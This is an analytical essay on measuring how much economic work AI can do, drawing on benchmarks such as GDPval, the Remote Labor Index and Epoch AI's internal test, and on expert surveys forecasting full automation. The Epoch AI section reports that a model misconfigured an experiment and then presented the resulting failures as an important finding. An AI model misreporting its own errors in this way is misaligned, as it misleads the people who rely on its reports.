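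His argument works well against a definition that uses a current list of work, but it assumes that new work will go to people first. This has usually been true because earlier machines could do only a narrow range of tasks. Weavers using power looms, for instance, spent more of their time fixing the machines and managing several at once, which the looms could not do. AI that learned new tasks as quickly and cheaply as people could take over new work as soon as it appeared. Korinek and Suh's example of prompt engineering suggests that new jobs may consist largely of old steps, some of which AI could already do.

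Bank tellers show how far a count of tasks can differ from a count of workers. According to Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015), which uses Bessen's figures, the number of cash machines grew from 60,000 in 1985 to 352,000 in 2002, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000. By 2002, machines would have automated a good part of the work on a 1985 list of tellers' tasks, but a count of tellers would have shown no automation.

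The number of tellers has since fallen sharply as customers moved to online banking. CareerPlanner, a careers site that reposts official US text, lists 502,700 tellers in 2016, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 339,200 in 2025, about a third fewer. The Bureau expects another 13 percent decline by 2035. The decline did not require a machine that could do everything a teller did, so checking each of the teller's remaining tasks against what machines could do would have been a poor way to predict it.

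New kinds of work have become a large part of employment. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compiled new US job titles over eight decades and linked them to census records. According to their summary in Microeconomic Insights, *The race between automation and new work*, slightly more than 60 percent of employment in 2018 was in job specialties introduced since 1940. They assumed that if half the titles in a broad occupation were new, half its workers held new kinds of job, rather than counting the workers in each specialty.

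MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* describes a later study by the same researchers, which used people's own descriptions of their occupations. The study found that 18 percent of US workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs introduced since 1970. The two estimates use different starting years and methods, so the gap between them does not show that new work has slowed down. Neither estimate measures new tasks directly. The title "conference planner" first appeared in 1990, but conference planners do many things that secretaries did before, while someone with an old title may do mostly new tasks.

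New work also pays more than existing work for similar people, but this premium shrinks as more people learn the skills. The premium is four times larger for new work linked to technology than for other new work. If AI learned these skills too, the premium could disappear sooner, and people might not keep doing the new tasks for long.

### Fixed and current lists

Suppose people in an economy work 100 paid hours. AI takes over tasks that filled 60 of them, and employers fill the freed time with new tasks, so people still work 100 hours. AI has automated 60 percent of the work if we count the hours the original tasks took, but 0 percent if we count the hours people are now paid for, because people work all of those hours.

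Some evidence suggests that employers do refill hours this way. Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses* quotes a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, in which new AI-related tasks were widespread but effects on earnings and recorded hours were no larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's launch. The study covers a period before AI agents could finish long pieces of work by themselves, so employers may not refill hours as easily now.

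A current list could instead include every task in the economy, whether people or AI do it. If each AI task counts for the hours people used to need for it, AI does 60 of 160 hours, or 38 percent. The table shows the result if this repeats, with AI taking over 60 percent of people's old and new tasks alike in each round.

| Round | Fixed list of original tasks | Current list of all work | Current list of paid human hours |
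|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 38% | 0% |
| 2 | 84% | 55% | 0% |
| 3 | 94% | 64% | 0% |
| 15 | Over 99.9% | 90% | 0% |

AI therefore reaches 90 percent of work in round 3 on the fixed list, in round 15 on the list of all work, and never on the list of human hours. Neither of the last two lists, which are kept current, can reach 100 percent while anyone has a paid job. The share on the list of human hours can be above zero only if it counts what AI could do rather than what it does. Even then, the share falls again once firms give that work to AI and people move to other work.

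Economists face a similar problem when they measure inflation. Suppose a household spends $50 on beef and $50 on chicken, and the price of beef doubles. The original basket now costs $150, a rise of 50 percent. But if the household switches entirely to chicken, its new basket costs the same as it would have before, a rise of 0 percent. An index that uses the old basket is called a Laspeyres index, and one that uses the new basket is called a Paasche index. Both are correct, but they measure different things, so an index can't be interpreted unless its basket is stated.

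Statistical agencies reduce the problem by updating the basket often and linking the results. Someone measuring automation could do the same by calculating each year what share of the previous year's paid hours AI had taken over. In the example, that share would be 60 percent in every round, showing rapid change even though total hours stayed the same.

A contract or a forecast needs a fixed list, with a stated base year and weights, because the parties must know in advance what would count as reaching the milestone. The base year should be recent, because if most employment is now in specialties that did not exist in 1940, a list from that year would leave out most of today's work. A government that wants to know whether people can still earn a living needs current hours and wages, since a fixed list could show 94 percent automation in an economy where everyone has a job. Workers choosing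 what to train for need a current list of tasks that shows which ones AI could soon do.

None of these lists is a good measure of whether AI is as generally capable as people. A better measure would be how long new tasks remain human work. If people kept each new task for decades, as they did after earlier inventions, Togelius would be right that the goal keeps moving. If AI could do new tasks as well and as cheaply as people from the day they appeared, new tasks would no longer protect anyone's job, and people would have work only where customers insisted on a human or the law required one.

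## How much work can AI do in 2026, counted in tasks and in jobs?

AI's results vary a lot with the kind of work. Its output was at least as good as a professional's on about 74 percent of office tasks that came with full instructions, and it completed 41 percent of whole freelance projects to a professional standard. In a test at one research organisation, it met the standard required of staff on none of the tasks. Nobody has yet tested AI on a complete job, so the evidence about jobs comes mostly from employment records, which show what employers have done, not what AI could do.

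### Office tasks with full instructions

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, compared AI with professionals in 44 occupations. The researchers started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US economic output. Within each, they chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those in which at least 60 percent of tasks were digital. Workers in the 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

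Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared unlabeled AI and human products, although some may have guessed which was which, for example because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

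Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, with 47.6 percent of its products judged at least as good as the professional's. In updated results, the top model reached roughly 74 percent. These percentages measure how AI compares with a professional, so 50 percent does not mean AI can do half of the tasks. If two equally good professionals competed and graders called a tenth of the comparisons ties, each would win or tie 55 percent of the time. Two human graders agreed only 71 percent of the time, so the comparisons are also partly a matter of taste.

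The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that, among the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5 still leads Claude Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA, a variant of GDPval. It ranks models against one another, so it does not show what share of tasks they do as well as a professional.

GDPval leaves out physical tasks, and up to 40 percent of the tasks in an occupation it covers may not be digital. It also leaves out work that involves talking to other people, using a company's own software or relying on a lot of unwritten knowledge. The prompts contain all the context a worker would normally have to find, and models did worse when the researchers removed some of it. Every occupation has the same number of tasks in the graded set, however many people work in it, so the result is an unweighted share of self-contained digital tasks.

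Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think this coverage is too broad. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, they argue that many tasks in the economy are not worth the price of the best models. Their test has 206 tasks from eleven fields where they expect those models to matter most, including chip design and cybersecurity, and it omits government and real estate. That is a sensible way to track the best models, but a score on such a test is weak evidence of the share of the economy's work that AI can do.

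### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index uses projects that clients paid for. According to The Decoder, it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. The projects include architecture, video, graphic design, data analysis and web applications. In one, a client wants a 3D model and realistic pictures of her engagement ring with a differently cut stone. The AI succeeds on a project if human evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the freelancer's.

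When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives success rates of 4.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Fable 5, all within eight months of the index's release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 in November, and about 21 percent for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

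Part of the early rise came from better testing conditions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, thinks the first evaluations probably understated what models could do. The Center for AI Safety later gave each model up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent to criticise the work until that agent approved it or the budget ran out. The later scores better reflect what AI can do now, but a trend line through all the scores exaggerates how fast the models themselves improved.

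The choice of judge can matter even more. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its results for four earlier models matched those of human evaluators. The judge then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3 percent, though it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude. A judge could miss this without opening the 3D file.

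Some definitions of AGI also require the work to be affordable. The Center allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. If it had spent the full $150 on every project, each success would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer's fee of $600. At a success rate of 41.3 percent, the same spending would come to about $360 per success. The true costs are probably lower, since the Center chose a limit that most projects would not reach, but a client would also have to pay somebody to check which projects had succeeded.

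The index covers more of a worker's responsibilities than GDPval does, but the AI still starts from a finished brief, whereas the freelancer who won the contract had to find the client, agree on a price and perhaps persuade the client to change the plan. The projects also lean towards design and multimedia, so 41.3 percent is not an estimate for remote work in general.

### Work inside one organisation

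Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over some of his tasks, and AI failed all of them. For a larger test in October, Epoch gave six models eleven tasks from areas such as graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Each model received roughly the context a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task with no human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

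Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, Astra set the text length limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included so much that the point was hard to see.

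*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when analysing a data centre. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

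An AI can get a high average grade on a set of tasks without passing any of them. Suppose a task has ten criteria and an AI has an 82 percent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It then meets all ten only 14 percent of the time. At 65 percent per criterion, that falls to about 1 percent. The criteria also differ in difficulty, and Hong and colleagues suspect that AI mainly meets the easier ones. In their example, AI proposes promising research directions but struggles to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

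The result of zero also depends on how Epoch chose the tasks. The researchers dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If they had kept it, the share automated in October would have been about one task in twelve. Any list regularly updated in this way could keep the score near zero for years while AI took over more and more of the work.

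The test is small, and Epoch's staff set the standard and graded the results. But it is the closest of the three to a normal job, because the AI has to navigate an organisation's files and expectations.

### Why success falls as the unit grows

The table compares the three tests.

| Test | Unit | Standard | Best result | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | One deliverable with full instructions | At least as good as a professional's | About 74% | Physical work, finding context, dealing with people |
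| Remote Labor Index | One paid freelance project | At least as good as the freelancer's | 41.3% | Physical work, winning and managing clients |
| Epoch AI's test | One task in an organisation | Acceptable from an employee | 0% | Physical work, long-term responsibility, other employers |

The tests cover different occupations and use different standards, and the model that scored 74 percent on GDPval is older than Fable 5.2. The results therefore don't show how one model performs on steadily larger pieces of the same work. Their order probably still reflects a real difference, because the tests that give the most instructions have the highest scores.

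In the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, and perhaps slightly better. The Center for AI Safety notes that AI struggles with some work that a skilled person finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, but can do digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours. METR's time horizons assume that longer tasks are harder, so they may describe software work better than remote work in general.

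A larger unit of work usually has more parts that must all be right and leaves more for the worker to find out for herself. A GDPval request specifies what to produce and includes the files, whereas a researcher at Epoch AI has to decide which experiment is worth running and notice when the result is an artefact of the set-up. Epoch AI expects high scores on tests of self-contained tasks to mean that people delegate more work to AI, as programmers do now, and not that AI can run whole professions.

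The number of freelancers AI could replace depends on how its successes are spread among them. If a freelancer completes five projects a month and AI has an independent 41.3 percent chance of succeeding on each, it could do all five in only 1.2 percent of months. If AI instead succeeded on every project of some specialists, such as illustrators, and on no one else's, it could replace 41 percent of freelancers.

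### Physical work and jobs that last months

None of the three tests includes physical work, although cooking, nursing, building and driving are all economically valuable. The newest evidence on physical work comes from robotics tests. According to Anthropic, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Fable 5.2 controlled real robots that solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap, without specific training for such tasks. On RoboDojo, a simulation of a two-armed robot, it outperformed the other general models and most systems built specifically to control robots.

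These results show that general models are improving at physical control, but they do not measure the share of physical work AI can do. A comparable test for nursing or plumbing would have to put robots in patients' rooms and under sinks, measure how often they succeeded, and compare their cost with a worker's wage. A robot that unscrews a bottle cap in a demonstration might still be too slow, fragile or expensive to use in a kitchen.

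Work that lasts for months is also largely unmeasured. Some benchmark tasks would take a person weeks, but an employee remembers why a client rejected last year's proposal, learns which colleague to ask and is responsible when a decision goes wrong. A test with one attempt per task can't measure any of this.

An informal experiment shows how hard it would be to measure how much work AI can do. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the management professor Ethan Mollick (2026) describes asking Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople about planned park and water projects. It then read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed by the plan if a team of his business students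 had produced it.

He stopped there, partly because he worried that the business would take customers' money and deliver something poor. He suspects he could make a real attempt at it with a few hours of human work a week. So the experiment shows that AI can plan a business, but it didn't test whether AI can run one. That test would have taken a year, and by then newer models would probably have replaced the one he was using.

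### Use and employment

Records of what people ask AI to do cover a much wider range of work than any test. Anthropic publishes such records for Claude in its Economic Index, and says that across four of these reports, 97 percent of the tasks people used Claude for were in categories that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as feasible for a language model. This supports the ratings only in part, because although people rarely use Claude for tasks rated infeasible, they could still be ignoring many of the tasks rated feasible, as Anthropic's low coverage figure for computer occupations suggests.

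Usage records also contain little information about whole jobs. If a thousand paralegals each use Claude to draft one letter, the records include a thousand instances of drafting, whether the firms employ the same number of paralegals afterwards or half as many. Distinguishing these outcomes requires employment data.

The clearest sign of an effect on employment is still the 19 percent gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found between young Americans in the most exposed jobs and their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found a milder pattern in France, where permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022 but total employment shows no discernible fall.

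Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring (Head Topics, 2026, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak labour market is at least part of the cause. A weak labour market could also be reducing hiring elsewhere, but that alone would not explain why the American decline is concentrated in exposed jobs.

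Call centres are a more direct case, because chatbots can handle many customers' questions from start to finish. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, 2026) estimates that employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half the workers who move on find other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually at lower pay.

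The decline is not universal. The Philippine industry association says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025 (The Straits Times, 2026, *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*). Companies may still be moving calls from expensive countries to cheaper ones while chatbots answer some calls. A global fall of 5.3 percent would be a poor estimate of both how many calls AI could answer and how many it already answers.

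### Has AGI arrived?

Around the start of 2026, evidence from whole projects was strongly against Dean Ball's claim that Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition of AGI. Human evaluators had passed only 3.3 percent of Remote Labor Index projects by a group of four models that included Opus 4.5. Cotra objected in Planned Obsolescence that Opus 4.5 could not do useful things that people do, such as run a profitable vending machine. She thought AI already outperformed experts at many tasks that need only one attempt, but lagged behind people in learning on the job and flexible long-term memory.

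Todd rejected similar claims about Claude Code and GPT-5.3. He listed several things that AI did worse than almost anyone, including managing a project for more than a couple of days, navigating websites and dealing with people trying to cheat it. He added that the best models could not beat children at Pokémon, a game that takes days but is simpler than most office jobs.

Parts of that list are now out of date. The best models score more than 40 percent on whole freelance projects. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Mantell and Stewart report that, within six months, models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a long strategy game, to winning more than 90 percent of games at its basic difficulty. At the highest difficulty, models win at most 20 percent, while top human players win an estimated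 85 percent.

Cotra's distinction between single attempts and learning on the job has held up better. The high scores come from tasks with one deliverable and full instructions, while the failures at Epoch come from work that depends on context and judgment. Mollick saw a similar weakness when he asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously difficult literature course as a website. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was too childish. The model made each correction within minutes, but Mollick had to point out the problems.

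GDPval suggests that AI now does "most economically valuable work" if the phrase means specified digital tasks and matching a professional is enough. If it means whole remote projects, AI's share is 41.3 percent, which is less than half, though another improvement as large as the last would take it past that threshold.

If the definition covers all paid work, the share of work that can be done remotely also matters. In the hypothetical economy from earlier, people could do 60 percent of hours, worth 71 percent of wages, remotely. Suppose that AI can do no physical work and that its success rate in each test applies to all remote work. The second assumption is generous, since the tests leave out so much.

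| Success rate on remote work | Share of all hours | Share of all wages |
|---|---|---|
| 74% (GDPval) | 44% | 53% |
| 41.3% (Remote Labor Index) | 25% | 30% |

AI does "most" of the work in only one of the four cases, the one that weights work by wages and uses the GDPval score. That result depends on counting ties as wins, although the charter requires AI to "outperform" people. If a tenth of the comparisons were ties, AI would have won 64 percent outright, and its share of wages would fall to 46 percent.

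The answer is clearest for jobs, since no test has shown AI doing everything in even one ordinary office job for a month, and no occupation in the employment data has disappeared. Ball's claim is much stronger for the models of late 2026 than it was for Opus 4.5, but only if we count tasks. It is still false on Todd's reading, under which an employer would prefer AI for almost any job.

Several recent judgments fall between the two positions. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but his definition requires only that AI match most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He says this excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, calls GPT-6 Astra "proto-AGI", a day after OpenAI's president welcomed the public to "the AGI era". Bauschard reads the charter as a claim about labour and thinks the ability to operate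 a computer turns a tool into something like a worker. He did not think Astra had been shown to outperform people at most valuable work.

Epoch's own hiring fits Todd's reading. Epoch knows the models' abilities unusually well and has already handed one chart-making task to AI, but in October 2026 it was still advertising jobs in research, design, product and media.

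## Why do forecasts for all tasks and for all jobs lie decades apart?

In the best-known survey of experts, respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but every job only by 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so AI that could do every task should also be able to do almost every job. Most of the gap probably comes from how respondents reacted to two differently worded questions, so it is a poor guide to how long jobs will last after their tasks are automated.

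### The two questions

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in October 2023. The 2,778 respondents, 15 percent of the researchers AI Impacts had reached, had published at six leading AI venues. The journal version of the results, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, came out in October 2025.

To keep the survey short, the researchers gave most questions to a random subset of respondents, asking 1,714 people about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 about full automation of labour (FAOL). The two definitions are almost the same. HLMI requires unaided machines to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and FAOL requires the same for every occupation.

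Both questions exclude work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so FAOL could arrive before any firm had replaced a worker. The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues omits this instruction from its summary of FAOL.

AI Impacts had used the same two questions in 2016 and 2022. The table shows the year in which the forecast chance of each milestone reaches 50 percent.

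| Survey | Respondents | Every task (HLMI) | Every job (FAOL) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The date for tasks hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, while the date for jobs moved 28 years later. The date for jobs then moved 48 years earlier in little more than a year. The dates for a 10 percent chance are much closer together. In 2023 they were 2027 for tasks and 2037 for jobs.

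### From answers to dates

The survey's dates of 2047 and 2116 were calculated from respondents' answers about probability. Half the respondents received three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and gave the number of years until the milestone would be that likely. The other half received three periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave the chance that the milestone would arrive within each. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The published date is the year in which the average probability reaches 50 percent.

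This method involves many choices. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines them using the raw answers. The table gives the median answer to each question.

| Question | Every task | Every job |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10 percent chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50 percent chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90 percent chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
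| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (jobs) | 50% | 10% |

The gap at even odds is therefore already 50 years before any curve-fitting or averaging. The choice of curve made little difference to the combined results, but averaging mattered more, especially for jobs. Adamczewski found that when respondents were asked about 2080 or 2100, many thought FAOL almost certain by then and many others thought it almost impossible.

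When respondents split into two such camps, one person's answer can move the average forecast by centuries. Suppose four of ten respondents are sure that AI will be able to do every job by 2060, and the other six are sure it will take until 2300. The average probability stays at 40 percent from 2060 until 2300, so the 50 percent date is 2300. If one of the six joined the first group, the date would move to 2060. This may be why the published date for jobs has changed so much from survey to survey. Averaging also explains some very late dates. Using the original method, Adamczewski calculated that the chance of FAOL reaches 80 percent only in 2843, compared with 2110 for HLMI.

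The same averaging brings the early dates closer together. A few people who expect FAOL very soon are enough to raise the average probability to 10 percent by 2037, although among respondents who gave a number of years, the median answer for a 10 percent chance was 40 years.

Even the form of the question changes the answer. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who were given periods and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The two forms are mathematically equivalent. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) had already reported this effect in the 2016 survey.

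### Possible explanations for the gap

The way tasks are bundled into jobs can't explain the gap between the forecasts for all tasks and for all jobs, because once AI can do every task, no job has a task left that needs a human worker. If anything, HLMI, the all-tasks milestone, is harder to reach, because some tasks belong to no occupation. Grace and colleagues called the two questions "logically similar" in 2017. Respondents might have read "every task" loosely, as "nearly every task", but the delays calculated earlier for that case were years, not several decades.

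A worker also coordinates tasks and takes responsibility for the result, which would justify a somewhat later date for jobs than for tasks. But coordinating work is itself a task, and the instruction to ignore the intrinsic advantages of being human removes at least part of a person's advantage in taking responsibility. Machines that can do everything else seem unlikely to need another 69 years to learn to coordinate.

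Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they point out two differences between the sets of questions. In the January 2024 preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest two more possible causes. The survey did not test any of the four directly, but some of its other results are relevant to them.

Respondents were told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption" only in the question about tasks, so those who expected a war or a collapse could have given a later date for jobs. But disruption is unlikely to explain the whole gap. According to Adamczewski, the chance of FAOL reaches 20 percent in 2051, by which time the chance of HLMI is above 50 percent. If the two milestones were the same event, disruption alone could explain this difference only if respondents saw at least a 60 percent chance of a disruption severe enough to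 prevent that event. That is hard to believe, since their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similar was 5 percent.

**Physical work.** The survey gives little support to the idea that respondents thought of occupations, but not tasks, as involving physical work. If they had, they should have expected manual jobs to last longest. Grace and colleagues asked the FAOL group to name an existing occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common categories were computing and mathematics (91 answers), the sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment and media (39). Healthcare includes surgeons, but none of the others is mainly manual. Respondents also expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, long before 2116.

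Some respondents may have dated FAOL by when firms would actually replace workers, despite the instruction not to. This is an easy misreading because the name "full automation of labour" describes a state of the economy, whereas "high-level machine intelligence" describes a machine. The mistake in the RAND report shows that careful readers can misread it in the same way. Factories took two to four decades to benefit from electricity, but even a delay that long would explain only part of the gap. Adoption could explain the whole gap only if respondents expected law or custom to protect jobs for much longer.

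The gap may come partly from the questions asked first. Before dating FAOL, respondents had to date the automation of four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, and date that too. Someone who has just put the automation of a hard job 80 years away can't consistently put the automation of all jobs any earlier. Respondents who dated HLMI did not have to think of the hardest task first.

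The evidence best fits the explanation that AI researchers give late dates when they consider their own work, which they know in detail and may also overrate. In 2016 the median date for automating the job of AI researcher was 80 years away for respondents who took their first degree in Europe, 109 years for those who took it in Asia and 124 years for those who took it in North America. But the Asian group expected AI to be able to do every task in 30 years, and the North American group in 74 years. Both groups therefore put a single job, which consists of tasks, at least 50 years later than all tasks. The word "occupation" alone did not make respondents cautious, because they expected truck drivers' work to become automatable in 10 to 13 years.

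Researchers could test the effect of question order by asking half of the HLMI group to name the hardest task to automate, and to estimate when it will be automated, before giving their HLMI forecast. If that half's HLMI forecast moved close to the forecast for all jobs, question order would be the main cause of the gap.

A third method in the 2023 survey gave a result much closer to the forecast for all tasks (HLMI) than to the one for all jobs (FAOL). Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This only weakly supports the earlier date. The estimate assumes that progress does not speed up, although 60 percent of respondents said it had been faster in the second half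 of their time in the field. Human-level results in separate areas of AI also might not add up to a system that could do a whole job.

### One date or two?

Adamczewski argues that it is best to treat the two questions as two wordings of one question. He combined the answers, giving tasks and jobs equal weight, and used the median response instead of the average. He also fitted curves that pass exactly through each person's three answers. This gives a 20 percent chance that AI will be able to do all tasks or jobs by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103.

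One reason to combine the answers is that readers rarely hear about both. Adamczewski checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint. Of the seven that gave a date for either milestone, six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both. The sample is small, but it suggests that most people who have heard of the survey know its 2047 date for tasks but not its 2116 date for jobs.

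If the questions describe different events, however, the combined date describes neither. Combining them also hides the best evidence that the respondents had no stable forecast. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in combining them, and he advises against reducing the results to a single year. The range from 2048 to 2103 is a fairer summary than either published date, as long as it comes with a warning about how much the respondents differed. The middle half of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere between 1 and 60 percent.

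### Surveys with other thresholds

A definition based on jobs doesn't always lead to a later date. In an earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the median expert gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, and a 90 percent chance by 2075. The survey's definition counted jobs, but its date was earlier than the 2016 date for "every task" because the definition required machines only to do most professions as well as a typical person. The sample also mattered, since according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, more than 40 percent of the 170 responses came from people at conferences on AGI, who gave the earliest dates.

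Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked only about tasks and varied the share that AI could do. They received 164 complete responses in the summer of 2018. The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5 percent of the tasks people were paid for, and would be able to do 40 percent in five years and 60 percent in ten. In the forecasts at even odds described earlier, going from 50 to 90 percent of tasks takes 15 years and going from 90 to 99 percent takes another 25, so the last few percent of tasks can add more years to a forecast than the 40 percent before them.

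Some respondents thought the last tasks would never be automated. Fifteen of the 164 gave an answer that amounted to "never" when asked about automating 99 percent of tasks, and five did so for 50 percent. Comments from some of them confirm that they meant "never" literally.

In 2018 the median respondent expected AI to be able to do 99 percent of tasks in 50 years, by 2068, but the 2016 survey's forecast for every task was 2061. Doing every task can't be easier than doing 99 percent of them. The inconsistency is mild, because the surveys had different respondents and methods, but it suggests that people asked about "every task" don't think about the hardest 1 percent, whereas people who have just answered questions about 50 and 90 percent are more likely to.

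### Dates that events have overtaken

The 2023 dates reflect what AI researchers believed a year after ChatGPT came out. The researchers also gave dates for 39 narrower milestones, each of which counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year. They expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, in 2050. In November 2026, a proof produced with AI settled one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis. They had also expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematical journals in 22 years, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis surely meets that standard too.

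One mathematics forecast in the 2016 survey was 24 years too late, but others may prove too early. Respondents expected AI to outperform people at driving trucks by 2027, and driverless trucks still run on only a limited set of routes. By 2023, the forecast dates for 15 of the survey's 18 narrow tasks had moved later and 3 had moved earlier. The errors seem to depend on the kind of work, so shifting every date by the same amount would improve some forecasts and worsen others.

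AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. Its announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes respondents' views as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Even this survey predates the AI agents that now complete whole freelance projects.

Newer forecasts have mostly been too cautious as well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that if the company heads said something would happen in six months, it was safe to expect it in six to eighteen.

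Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year, but models reached 94 percent by September.

These results concern benchmarks and revenue over a short period, so they support an earlier date for HLMI more than for FAOL. FAOL requires every occupation to be automatable, and a model can improve quickly at mathematics without learning to repair a roof. The results are also a reason to distrust rankings based on reputation, since superforecasters earned theirs mostly on geopolitical questions, where assuming that little will change often works well.

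### Forecasts made in 2026

Recent forecasts often have narrower targets. Mertens and colleagues, who had workers grade AI output, estimate that if current trends continue, the best models will complete most text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030. Their estimate extrapolates from measurements rather than opinions, but it covers only tasks that a language model could speed up. It is also for individual tasks, not whole jobs. If a job had twenty such tasks and failures were independent, AI would complete all of them to that standard between 8 and 54 percent of the time.

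The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts the automation of one occupation. Its milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", is reached roughly when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, all the forecasters expect this in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. Before that update, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029.

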